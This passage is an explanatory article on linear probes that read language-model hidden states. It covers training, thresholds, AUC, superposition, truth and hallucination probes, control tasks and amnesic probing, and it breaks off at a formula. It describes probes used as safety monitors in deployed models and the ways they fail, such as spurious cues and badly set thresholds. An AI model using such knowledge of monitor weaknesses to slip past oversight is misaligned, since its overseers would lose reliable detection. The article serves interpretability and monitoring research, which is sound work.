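# Reading the hidden states of language models: how accurate linear probes are, and whether sparse representations help

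## What is a linear probe, and what does its accuracy measure?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes the numbers a neural network computes internally and predicts some property of the input, such as whether a text is about sport, whether a statement is false, or whether a request seeks help with a cyberattack. The probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Researchers use probes to find out what a language model encodes as it processes text. Developers use them as monitors, because the model computes these numbers anyway and a probe adds very little computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that its probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model doing the same classification. Its findings informed the probes that Google DeepMind has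 deployed in its Gemini models.

Probes are often less accurate than a monitor needs to be. One proposed explanation is that language models represent more properties in their hidden states than those states can keep separate. If so, separating the properties should help, and researchers have proposed doing this with sparse autoencoders, small networks trained for that purpose. Researchers still disagree about whether sparse autoencoders improve probes in practice.

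The linear-classifier probe originated in work on images. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached separate linear classifiers at many points inside an image-recognition network and measured how well each one predicted the content of the picture. They compared the probes to thermometers and insisted that a probe must not influence the network it measures. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the probes' error rate fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the deepest point they tested, with almost no increases along the way.

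### Where a hidden state comes from

Language models operate on tokens, which can be whole words or smaller pieces of words (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). Given the tokens so far, the model estimates how likely each possible token is to come next.

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer first replaces each token with a list of numbers, the token's embedding, and then passes the lists through a stack of layers (GPT-3, for example, has 96). Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the two blocks that make up a layer. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens in the text. The feed-forward block then transforms what has accumulated at the token's own position. Neither block overwrites the list. Each computes a change and adds it, so that,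 in the form *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives:

state after layer ℓ = state after layer ℓ − 1 + attention output + feed-forward output

Interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer the model converts the sum into probabilities for the next token.

A hidden state, or activation, is the value of the sum for one token after one layer. It is a vector of *d* numbers, where *d* is typically a few thousand. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives a range from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. A 200-token text in a 40-layer model produces 8,000 such vectors, and anyone training a probe has to choose which to use. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes a model that replaces the plain sum, so that each block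 receives a learned weighted mixture of earlier outputs.

Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space of the residual stream and adjust the model's weights to match without changing the model's behaviour. We therefore have no particular reason to expect a single entry of a hidden state, such as the 700th, to stand for sport or for falsehood, so a probe has to weigh all the entries together. They also note that, apart from a normalisation step, every layer takes its input from the residual stream through weighted sums. A linear probe uses the same kind of operation, which is a reason to prefer it to a more elaborate classifier.

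### How to train a probe

Training a probe starts with labelled texts. For a probe that detects falsehood, these are statements that someone has marked true or false, such as the claim that the Spanish word *fruta* means "goat". For *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) assembled 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels and texts from 5 to 1,024 tokens long. In one dataset, the labels record whether a newspaper headline ran on the front page, and in another, whether a tweet expresses happiness. The labels come from outside the model, so the probe learns whatever they happen to track, including any mistakes.

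The researcher then runs the unmodified model on every text and stores one hidden state per text. The last token is a common choice because attention draws only on earlier positions, so only the final token can have received information from the entire text. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, chose their token by experiment. They ran a model on a true statement and a false one, swapped individual hidden states between the two runs, and checked which swaps changed the model's verdict. The states at the end of the statement and at its closing punctuation mattered, so they probed the punctuation mark, at layer 15 in the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. The statement's last word was a worse choice because statements ending in "China" sometimes clustered together there whether or not they were true. Kramár and colleagues instead keep the hidden states of all tokens,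 and their basic linear probe averages the score over the text. Researchers usually choose the layer by trial. Kantamneni and colleagues chose layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B because their baseline probes, which were trained directly on hidden states, did best there.

Next comes the fitting of the weights. The standard method is logistic regression, which turns a hidden state *h* into a probability *p* that the property is present:

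p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Here *w* · *h* is the weighted sum w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … over all *d* entries, *b* is a constant, and σ maps any score to a value between 0 and 1. Training searches for the *w* and *b* that minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log *p* over the positive examples and −log(1 − *p*) over the negative ones. A confident wrong answer adds far more to this loss than a hesitant one. As Alain and Bengio note, the problem is convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a local optimum. A probe with thousands of weights and perhaps a thousand training texts can still overfit by fitting chance patterns in the sample, so researchers usually add a penalty on large weights.

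A difference-of-means probe (also called a mass-mean probe) needs no search at all:

w = (mean hidden state of the positive examples) − (mean hidden state of the negative examples)

The difference of means depends only on the centres of the two groups, whereas logistic regression takes every example into account and can find a better dividing direction when the centres are a poor guide (*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, 2026). In practice the gap may be small. Marks and Tegmark found the two methods about equally accurate in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 models, though the difference of means did worse in the 7-billion one. The difference of means also takes little computation, so it is easy to repeat. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) reports each result over 100 probes, each fitted to a different random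 sample, normally of 1,600 sentences. The spread of the scores shows how much they depend on which sentences were sampled.

Turning a probe's score into a decision requires a threshold. For logistic regression the default is *p* = 0.5. For a difference-of-means probe, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) places the threshold halfway between the average scores of the two classes. Neither rule accounts for how serious each kind of mistake is. Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold on a separate validation set by minimising a weighted mix of false alarms and misses, giving the most weight to false alarms on ordinary, harmless traffic.

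Finally, the researcher tests the probe on texts that were not used in any earlier step. Marks and Tegmark train on a random 80% of a dataset and keep 20% for testing. Kantamneni and colleagues try ten settings for each probing method, pick the best on validation data, and only then evaluate it on a test set, which averages 1,945 examples. Picking the best setting on the test set would inflate the result, because some of the ten would do well there by chance.

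### Accuracy, error rates and AUC

Accuracy is the share of all examples that the probe classifies correctly. The true positive rate is the share of positive examples that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of negative examples that it flags. All three depend on the threshold. AUC ("area under the curve") is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so it doesn't depend on the threshold. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and an AUC of 1 means that every positive example scores higher than every negative one.

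Suppose a probe for harmful requests produces these scores on ten new texts:

| Requests | Scores |
|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.46, 0.41, 0.38, 0.33, 0.27 |
| Harmless | 0.30, 0.22, 0.15, 0.12, 0.08 |

There are 25 ways to pair a harmful request with a harmless one, and the harmful request has the higher score in 24 of them. The exception is the pair 0.27 and 0.30. The AUC is therefore 24/25, or 0.96. What the probe achieves as a classifier is another matter:

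| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.32 | 80% | 0% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 100% | 20% | 90% |
| 0.10 | 100% | 80% | 60% |

At the default threshold of 0.5, the probe flags nothing, and its accuracy is no better than chance. This can easily happen when new texts all score lower than the training texts did. Subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't change the ranking, and so doesn't change the AUC, but it leaves a fixed threshold too high.

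The two middle rows have the same accuracy, but at 0.32 the probe misses one harmful request, while at 0.25 it flags one in five harmless users. Accuracy also depends on the mix of examples. If only one request in a hundred is harmful, a probe that never flags anything is 99% accurate.

Which measure to report depends on the purpose. Kantamneni and colleagues rightly use AUC to compare probing methods, because it doesn't depend on the choice of a single threshold. Someone who runs a monitor must choose one threshold, usually one that permits very few false alarms, and AUC averages over many thresholds that nobody would use. Kramár and colleagues therefore report weighted error rates at the threshold they selected.

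### What a score reveals about the hidden state

A probe's accuracy measures how easily the probe can extract information from a hidden state, not how much information the state contains. Alain and Bengio warned against confusing the two. In an image classifier, each layer computes its output from the layer before, so a deeper layer cannot hold more information about whether a photograph shows a lion. Yet their probes did better on deeper layers, because the information had become easier to extract. They illustrated the difference with a picture of a lion and a printout of the picture's raw computer code, which contains the same information but is much harder for a person to use. Even an untrained network can make information easier to extract. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, layers with random weights cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%.

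*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) defines this distinction precisely for language models. A feature is a property of the text, such as being about cats, with a numerical strength that is zero when the property is absent. Linear representation means that the hidden state is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength. Linear accessibility means that some weighted sum of the hidden state's entries gives a feature's strength to within a small error. Linear representation describes how the model stores features, and it does not guarantee that a weighted sum can read them.

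Their illustration uses two features, "cat" and "happy", in a hidden state with only two entries. A text about a cat has the hidden state (1, 0), and a happy text has (0.6, 0.8). A happy text about a cat has the sum of the two, (1.6, 0.8), and a text with neither property has (0, 0). Because the two directions are not at right angles, a probe that measures along the cat direction, with weights (1, 0), gives a happy text without a cat a score of 0.6 instead of 0. The weights (1, −0.75) correct this error, giving 1 for the cat text, 0 for the happy text and 1 for the happy text about a cat. Both features are linearly accessible (the weights for "happy" are 0 and 1.25), even though the best direction for detecting cats differs from the direction in which the model stores the "cat" feature.

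The same picture shows why the two training methods can give different directions. If happiness is equally common in texts with and without cats, the difference of means is exactly (1, 0), the storage direction. Logistic regression tilts towards (1, −0.75), where the gap between the classes is widest. Marks and Tegmark consider this tilt a weakness for finding the direction a model uses for truth, but it is an advantage for someone who only wants to classify similar texts correctly.

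If we add a third feature, "question", at (−0.6, 0.8), the hidden state has to hold three features in two entries. Researchers call storing more features than there are dimensions superposition. A question about a cat lands at (0.4, 0.8), on the straight line between the plain question at (−0.6, 0.8) and the happy text at (0.6, 0.8), neither of which mentions a cat. A linear probe draws a straight boundary across the plane and labels one side "cat". Any boundary that puts the happy text and the plain question on the no-cat side also puts everything between them there, including the question about a cat. The eight possible combinations of the three features still occupy eight different points, so a decoder free to use any rule could tell them all apart. The features are linearly represented, but "cat" is not linearly accessible, because no choice of weights and threshold classifies every combination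 correctly.

The problem is smaller when few features are active at once. Suppose that no text has more than one of the three features. The weights (1, −0.75) with a threshold of 0.5 then classify every text correctly, since the cat text scores 1, the happy text 0 and the question −1.2. The scores still don't measure the strength of "cat" correctly, because the question should also score 0, but a yes-or-no probe only needs each score to fall on the correct side of the threshold. Each text is about only a small fraction of the things a text could be about, so a model might lose little by storing features in superposition. Garg and colleagues proved bounds on how many dimensions linear reading requires when few features are active, and the number is larger than for non-linear reading.

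A low linear-probe score therefore does not necessarily mean that the feature is absent from the hidden state, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) stress in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field. The feature may be present in a form that no weighted sum can detect, or the researcher may have picked the wrong layer or token. One check is to train a more flexible classifier on the same hidden states, as *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness* does for true and false medical answers, using a neural network with 128 hidden units. A clear improvement over the linear probe would indicate that a single direction misses part of the signal. If the two score about the same, the result is harder to interpret, because a network that small, trained on the same limited set of labelled texts, may miss the same things as the linear probe.

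## Which properties can linear probes read, and how accurately?

A linear probe can identify code written in C almost without error, but a probe on the same layer of the same model does only slightly better than chance at telling whether a medical text is about a digestive disease. Probes for some other properties, such as whether a statement is true, do much better than chance but still make many mistakes.

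### A survey of 113 properties

Both examples come from the 113 yes-or-no datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues assembled. The team included difficult tasks to avoid looking only where success was likely, as they explain in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a post on the AI safety site Alignment Forum. Most of their experiments use Google's Gemma-2-9B, and they repeated the main ones on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Each probe reads the hidden state of the last token and is trained on 1,024 labelled texts, or on all of them if the dataset has fewer. In Llama, layer 16 was the best for probing by a slim margin. It is about halfway through the model, as layer 20 is in Gemma.

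Kantamneni and colleagues tried five kinds of classifier on the hidden states: logistic regression, logistic regression on a compressed version of the hidden states, a method that copies the labels of the most similar training texts, an ensemble of decision trees, and a small neural network. The last three can learn nonlinear boundaries, but plain logistic regression most often had the highest test AUC. There were few training texts, though, so the hidden states may still contain information that a weighted sum misses.

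The table below gives the AUC of logistic regression on eleven of the datasets. The right-hand column is for a probe that reads every token instead of only the last. It learns one set of weights to score each token for the property, as an ordinary linear probe does, and another to determine how much each token's score counts in the average.

| Property | AUC, last token | AUC, all tokens |
|---|---|---|
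| Code is in C | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| Medical text concerns colon cancer | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Place is in the United States | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Text message is spam | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Athlete plays basketball | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| Second sentence neither follows from the first nor contradicts it | 0.856 | 0.844 |
| Place in New York City is in Manhattan | 0.780 | 0.872 |
| Tweet is hate speech | 0.722 | 0.812 |
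| Tweet expresses sadness | 0.710 | 0.777 |
| Common-sense claim is true | 0.695 | 0.697 |
| Medical text concerns a digestive disease | 0.618 | 0.655 |

Linear probes score high on most datasets. The appendix lists separate results for 46 datasets, and the last-token probe has an AUC of at least 0.95 on 32 and at least 0.99 on 21. Its AUC is below 0.9 on eleven and below 0.8 on seven. The easy properties are mostly ones that can be identified from a few words in the text, such as its topic, its language or the presence of a particular phrase. But scores can differ widely for the same kind of property. The two medical tasks, which come from different collections, both involve identifying what a text is about, but one has the highest AUC in the table and the other has the lowest.

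Reading all the tokens, rather than only the last, helps with some of the hard tasks. The AUC rises by about 0.09 for hate speech and for places in Manhattan, and by 0.07 for sadness, so the last token's hidden state evidently lacked some information that earlier tokens contained. For common-sense claims and for the logical relation between two sentences, the extra tokens barely change the AUC or slightly lower it, so the choice of token isn't what limits the probes on these tasks.

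*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) found linear probes almost as accurate on a small Llama model as on a larger one. Across 113 yes-or-no tasks, the average AUC was 0.92 for the model with 1 billion parameters and 0.94 for the one with 8 billion, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap. Using only the most predictive entry of the hidden state, found by searching all of them, gave an average AUC of just 0.77 in both models. The probes' accuracy therefore depends on combining many entries, which is consistent with models not having a separate entry for each property.

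### The truth of a statement

Truth is a harder test for a probe than topic, because the wording of a statement may not show whether it is true. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan" have the same form and subject, so a probe that separates them has to draw on what the model has learned about the world. Truth is also a more useful test, since a reliable truth probe could expose false output.

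In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell made an influential early attempt to detect false statements from a model's hidden states. They recorded the hidden states of OPT-6.7b and Llama-2-7b at five of the 32 layers, from the sixteenth to the last. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes how they trained a small neural network on statements about five topics and tested it on a sixth, so that it could not succeed by learning facts about the test topic. The network was right 71% of the time, according to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on deception by language models. When they instead asked the model itself whether the statements were true, with five worked examples in the prompt, the accuracy was 53%. The hidden states thus contained information about falsehood that the model's answers did not reflect.

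This classifier was not linear, but Marks and Tegmark showed that a weighted sum can also separate true statements from false ones. Their result suggests that models have a "truth direction", a single direction in the space of hidden states along which true and false statements differ.

A direction that separates true from false statements in one dataset may represent something other than truth. *Truth is Universal* (2024) points out that Azaria and Mitchell trained their classifier only on affirmative statements. When Levinstein and Herrmann tested it on negated statements, such as "Paris is not in Japan", it failed to generalise. They concluded that it had learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not elsewhere.

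An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a hidden state has two entries. The first is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The second is 2 if the two places in the statement are often mentioned together, as Paris and France are, and −2 if they are not. We train one difference-of-means probe on the two affirmative statements below and another on all four.

| Statement | Truth | Hidden state | Score after training on affirmative statements | Score after training on all four |
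|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
| Paris is in Japan | false | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
| Paris is not in France | false | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Japan | true | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |

The first probe has the weights (2, 4), so it relies mainly on whether the places belong together. With a threshold of 0, it classifies both affirmative statements correctly and both negated ones wrongly. It would get a perfect score on further affirmative statements, so testing it only on those would not reveal the problem. The second probe has the weights (2, 0) and classifies all four statements correctly. The model in this example does encode truth along a single direction, and the first probe misses it only because its training data did not separate truth from association.

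### Errors in a model's own answers

Catching a model's mistakes requires probes that work on text the model wrote itself, which is less uniform than a researcher's list of statements. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) had four models from the Mistral and Llama 3 families, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, answer questions from ten datasets in their own words. They compared each answer with the known correct one and trained linear probes to predict from a single hidden state whether the answer was right.

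Most earlier work probed the last token of the question or of the answer. Orgad and colleagues found that probes work better on the "exact answer tokens", the words that determine whether the answer is correct. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", for example, the only such word is "Hartford". They use a language model to find these tokens automatically. The following table compares probes at the two positions with the best method that doesn't use a probe. The methods without probes either compute a confidence score from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words or ask the model whether its answer is true.

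| Model and dataset | Best AUC without a probe | Probe on last token | Probe on exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, trivia questions | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mistral, pronoun questions | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral, mathematics | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3, trivia questions | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3, pronoun questions | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3, mathematics | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

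Changing the position raises the AUC by 0.02 to 0.18. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026), a later study of how models encode their errors, concentrates on exact tokens for this reason. The probe's advantage over confidence scores varies just as much. It is largest on the pronoun questions, which come from WinoBias, a dataset that tests for stereotypes about men's and women's occupations. On these questions the model's confidence is almost uninformative, but the hidden states still separate right answers from wrong ones well. On trivia and mathematics, Llama 3's probabilities come fairly close to matching the probe.

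A probe on the last token of the question reaches AUCs of 0.72 to 0.82 on the same three datasets. The model has not yet written an answer that could be true or false, so the probe must be detecting how likely the model is to get the question right. Some of the accuracy of error probes may therefore reflect the difficulty of the question. Difficulty can't account for all of it, because Orgad and colleagues found that their probes can also distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question. In some cases the hidden states indicated the correct answer even though the model consistently gave a wrong one.

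A probe trained on one dataset worked on another only if both required similar skills, such as recalling facts. When the skills differed, as with recalling facts and judging whether a film review is positive, the probes did no better than confidence scores and sometimes did worse. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models encode several different notions of truth, and they advise caution in deploying such probes.

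Their conclusion may not contradict the truth direction, because the two sets of experiments tested different kinds of tasks. Marks and Tegmark used short factual statements that all require similar knowledge, and Orgad and colleagues also found transfer between tasks of this kind. Poor transfer could also occur because a probe relies on cues specific to its training dataset, as the first Paris probe did. Such a probe would fail on other datasets even if the model had a common truth feature. The failures are therefore strong evidence that a probe trained on one task is not a general error detector, but weaker evidence about how many truth features a model has.

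### Where accuracy stands in 2026

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) tests probes for hallucination on Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models are quantised, which means their weights are stored with fewer digits to save memory. On three benchmarks of natural text, the probes are at least 80% accurate at the best layer. On a synthetic benchmark, small neural-network probes reach 97.5% to 99.2% accuracy, with AUCs of at least 0.998. Linear and neural-network probes perform nearly identically across layers, so the extra flexibility of a neural network appears to add little.

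*Grounding Probes* (October 2026) uses linear probes to detect whether a response contains claims that the accompanying source material doesn't support. It probes the hidden states of a second model, the observer, rather than those of the model that wrote the response. The observer is given both the response and the source material, so the task doesn't require knowing whether the claims are true. On RAGTruth, a standard dataset for this task, probes on four observers reach AUCs of 0.879 to 0.894.

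The same observers do far worse when asked directly whether any part of the response is unsupported. Scoring the responses by the probability of a "yes" gives AUCs of 0.418 to 0.728, the lowest of which is worse than guessing. Both methods require a single run of the model, so the probe doesn't save compute. As in Azaria and Mitchell's experiment, the hidden states contain more usable information than the answer does. All four observers received the same prompt, so it is hard to say how much of this gap comes from the wording of the question.

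Across these results, good truth and hallucination probes reach an AUC of about 0.8 to 0.95 on natural text. The figures from October 2026 fall within the range that Orgad and colleagues measured two years earlier. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but there is no sign of a major improvement.

Orgad and colleagues usually got their best results from the middle to later layers, which is broadly consistent with the results on the 113 datasets. The studies also agree that model size has a modest effect. In *Grounding Probes*, the largest observer has 4.7 times as many parameters as the smallest, which has about 3 billion, yet the probes' AUCs differ by only 0.015. Direct questioning improves more with size, from 0.661 to 0.728 within the Qwen family, but still does much worse than the probes. None of these measurements covers companies' current flagship models, which are much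 larger, so the trend may not continue there.

### Which properties plateau

Probes tend to be less accurate on properties that no single word or phrase determines. Some of these properties require the model to compare a text with knowledge about the world, as with common-sense claims or the correctness of an answer. Others depend on how two sentences relate. Still others are judgements on which people disagree, such as whether a tweet is hateful or merely offensive. In the results above, the AUC for these properties is mostly between 0.7 and 0.95, while the AUC for topics and languages is often above 0.99.

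These ranges are not upper limits. Scores for truth probes alone run from 0.695 on common-sense claims in Gemma-2-9B to at least 0.998 on the synthetic benchmark, so a statement such as "truth probes are 90% accurate" means little without the name of the test.

Labeling errors also affect a probe's measured accuracy. One of the 113 datasets, CoLA, contains sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical, and some of the labels look wrong. For example, "An example of these substances be tobacco" is labeled grammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority verdict contradicted the label in 25% of cases. In an earlier check, native English speakers disagreed with 13% of the labels. If 13% of the labels are wrong, a probe that judged grammar perfectly would have a measured accuracy of 87%.

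Flaws in a dataset can also raise a probe's score. The last-token probe distinguishes human writing from ChatGPT's with an AUC of 0.975, but Kantamneni and colleagues found that the ChatGPT texts more often end in a full stop and the human texts in a space, and the probe reads that last token. They also identify three news-topic tasks in which text length almost separates the classes. The appendix gives individual scores for two of these, both 1.000. Some of the near-perfect results in the survey may therefore be weak evidence that probes can read the property the dataset is named for.

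Finally, the result depends on how common the property is in the test set. *Grounding Probes* reports F1, a score between 0 and 1 that is high only if most of the probe's flags are correct and it finds most of the hallucinations. On the whole test set, 34.9% of responses contain a hallucination, and the probe's F1 at a threshold of 0.5 is 0.763. A dedicated detector scores higher, at 0.792, although the probe ranks the responses better. On text from two models that hallucinate in only about 10% of their responses, the probe's F1 drops to about 0.40.

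Much of such a drop follows from the lower hallucination rate alone. Suppose a probe flags 80% of the responses that contain a hallucination and 15% of those that don't. If 350 of 1,000 responses contain one, the probe correctly flags 280 and wrongly flags about 98, which gives an F1 of 0.77. If only 100 contain one, it correctly flags 80 and wrongly flags 135, and its F1 falls to 0.51 even though its error rates haven't changed. *Grounding Probes* measured a steeper drop than this, and also found that its probe's probabilities become less reliable as the hallucination rate moves away from the test set's average.

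## Does a high score show that the model uses the information?

Orgad and colleagues found that a model's hidden states can indicate the right answer even when the model consistently gives a wrong one, so a model's answer does not always reflect information that a probe can detect.

A high score therefore has several possible explanations. The probe may have learned the task from its training labels, using the hidden state only as a detailed description of the text. The model may have encoded the property in a form that the probe can read but later layers don't use. Or the later layers may use the property in their computation. A probe can work as a monitor in all of these cases, although one that relies on a correlated cue may fail on new data. But explaining or changing the model's behaviour requires knowing which case applies.

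### Has the probe learned the task by itself?

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, raised this question about part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. Many words almost always have the same part of speech. A probe that can recognise individual words could therefore score well by memorising one tag per word, even if the model did nothing to represent grammar. To find out how much a probe can memorise, Hewitt and Liang built a control task:

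1. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 tags at random, with common tags more likely than rare ones.
2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence. "Love" might become an adverb throughout.
3. Train the same kind of probe on the same hidden states, but with the random tags as labels.
4. Subtract its accuracy on held-out sentences from the accuracy of the real probe. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

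The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can get them right only by memorising which tag goes with each word. Hewitt and Liang ran the test on ELMo, a 2018 language model that predates today's transformers. The table gives percentages for a linear probe and for neural networks with one hidden layer.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
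| Network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network scores 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real tags and 21.6 points higher on the random ones. Its 97.3% on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo, because it could have done nearly as well if the hidden states revealed only the identity of each word. The linear probe memorises less, so its score depends more on how the model has arranged the information. This is a reason to use simple probes, although even the linear probe can memorise, and it got 71.2% of the random tags right.

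A simple probe can also be less accurate. In finding the word that another word grammatically depends on, the simplest probe reached 89.0% accuracy and the large network 92.3%. The network scored higher still on the control task, at 93.0%, so its selectivity was negative.

A probe's control score, its accuracy on random tags, also depends on how easily words can be identified from the hidden states. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help with both real and random tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found the same problem with a probe that prompts the model instead of training a separate classifier. The probe got 74.48% of the random tags right, which would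 make it look unselective, although another test in the paper had indicated the opposite.

A control task also has to match the shortcut it is meant to rule out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will produce the right answer when researchers insert it into another run. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average AUC of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone cannot explain their scores.

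### If the text already contains the information, what does a probe measure?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the distinction between a probe that has learned the task and a hidden state that encodes the property. They define probing as an estimate of mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here *T* is the label and *R* the hidden state. H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, before seeing the hidden state, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing it. A probe's expected cross-entropy loss can't be lower than H(T | R), so H(T) minus the loss is a lower bound on the information the hidden state carries about the label. Because a probe with a lower loss gives a tighter bound, Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, however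 complex. They also object that selectivity penalises memorisation, which is part of knowing a language.

They also argue, more radically, that the hidden states contain exactly as much information about the label as the text does, provided that different sentences always produce different hidden states. The hidden states can't hold more than the text, just as a deeper layer can't hold more than the layer before it, and they don't hold less, because one could in principle recover the sentence from them. This argument doesn't require training a probe.

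Measurements by Pimentel and colleagues show why probing is still useful despite this. They compared BERT, a transformer from 2018, with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. BERT's hidden state identifies both the word and its context, so in theory it contains at least as much information about the part of speech as the fastText vector. Yet the estimate for BERT was lower in six of eleven languages, by 0.13 bits in Turkish and by almost nothing in Telugu. They attribute this to the difficulty of learning from limited data. So even their deep networks, each the best of 50 attempts, were partly measuring how easy the information was to extract.

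BERT outperformed fastText in all eleven languages at naming the grammatical relation between two words, which requires more context. The largest gain was in English, where the uncertainty about the label was initially 4.48 bits and fell to 1.00 with fastText and 0.45 with BERT. The 0.55-bit difference between them is about 12% of the initial uncertainty, so a high score on a grammatical task may depend much more on the words themselves than on anything the model has computed from the sentence.

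Truth probes are a useful test of the objection. In the information-theoretic sense, the sentence "Paris is in Japan" is enough to determine whether it is true, because an ideal reader would already know the geography. But a probe trained on a thousand sentences about other cities has no training data on where Paris is, so it has to rely on the model's knowledge to classify the sentence correctly.

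The objection thus supports Alain and Bengio's narrower reading of a high score, as a measure of how easy the property is to extract. Ease of extraction is a fact about the model, not the text. Pimentel and colleagues themselves recommend studying it, and *Before the Choice* (2026) also studies how a model organises existing information. Pimentel and colleagues' advice to use the strongest probe makes sense for estimating total information, but not for measuring linear accessibility, which by definition concerns linear probes.

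*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) gives one way to measure how easily a probe can extract information from hidden states. It counts the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states, including the bits used to describe or learn the probe. If two probes are equally accurate, the one that needs a more elaborate rule or more examples gets a worse score.

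### Does the model's behaviour change when the property is removed?

A property can be easy to extract from a model's hidden states even if the model doesn't use it, so testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe on BERT's hidden states and deleted the directions it used. They repeated this with a new probe on what was left until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered hidden states to the part of BERT that predicts words. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

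| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction before | Word prediction after | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.34% | 94.12% | 61.92% | 89.65% |
| Named entities | 93.53% | 94.00% | 83.14% | 92.56% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.12% | 94.00% | 94.21% | 93.75% |

The phrase-start probe is far more accurate than always guessing the most common label, which would be right 59.25% of the time, but removing phrase-start information does not make BERT worse at predicting words. BERT may have used the information in earlier layers. The result also depends on whether BERT can see the words it is predicting. It could in this experiment, which is why its accuracy was so high. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words, removing phrase-start information lowered accuracy from 57.71% to 56.89%, a small loss but larger than the loss from random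 removal.

Deleting many directions can damage more than the target property. For a finer set of 45 part-of-speech tags, the procedure removed 585 directions, and removing 585 random directions alone cut word-prediction accuracy to 56.47%. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment and found that random removal did more harm than targeted removal for two of the three properties they tested. They then tried a gentler method that deletes one difference-of-means direction per tag. For the 45 tags, this cut accuracy from 94.12% to 65.39%, while deleting 45 random directions left it at 93.85%. BERT seems to rely on part of speech, but the original method exaggerated how much. For the 12 broader tags, accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points with the gentler method, compared with 32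 in the original experiment.

Many researchers delete only the single direction that their probe found:

h′ = h − (h · ŵ) ŵ

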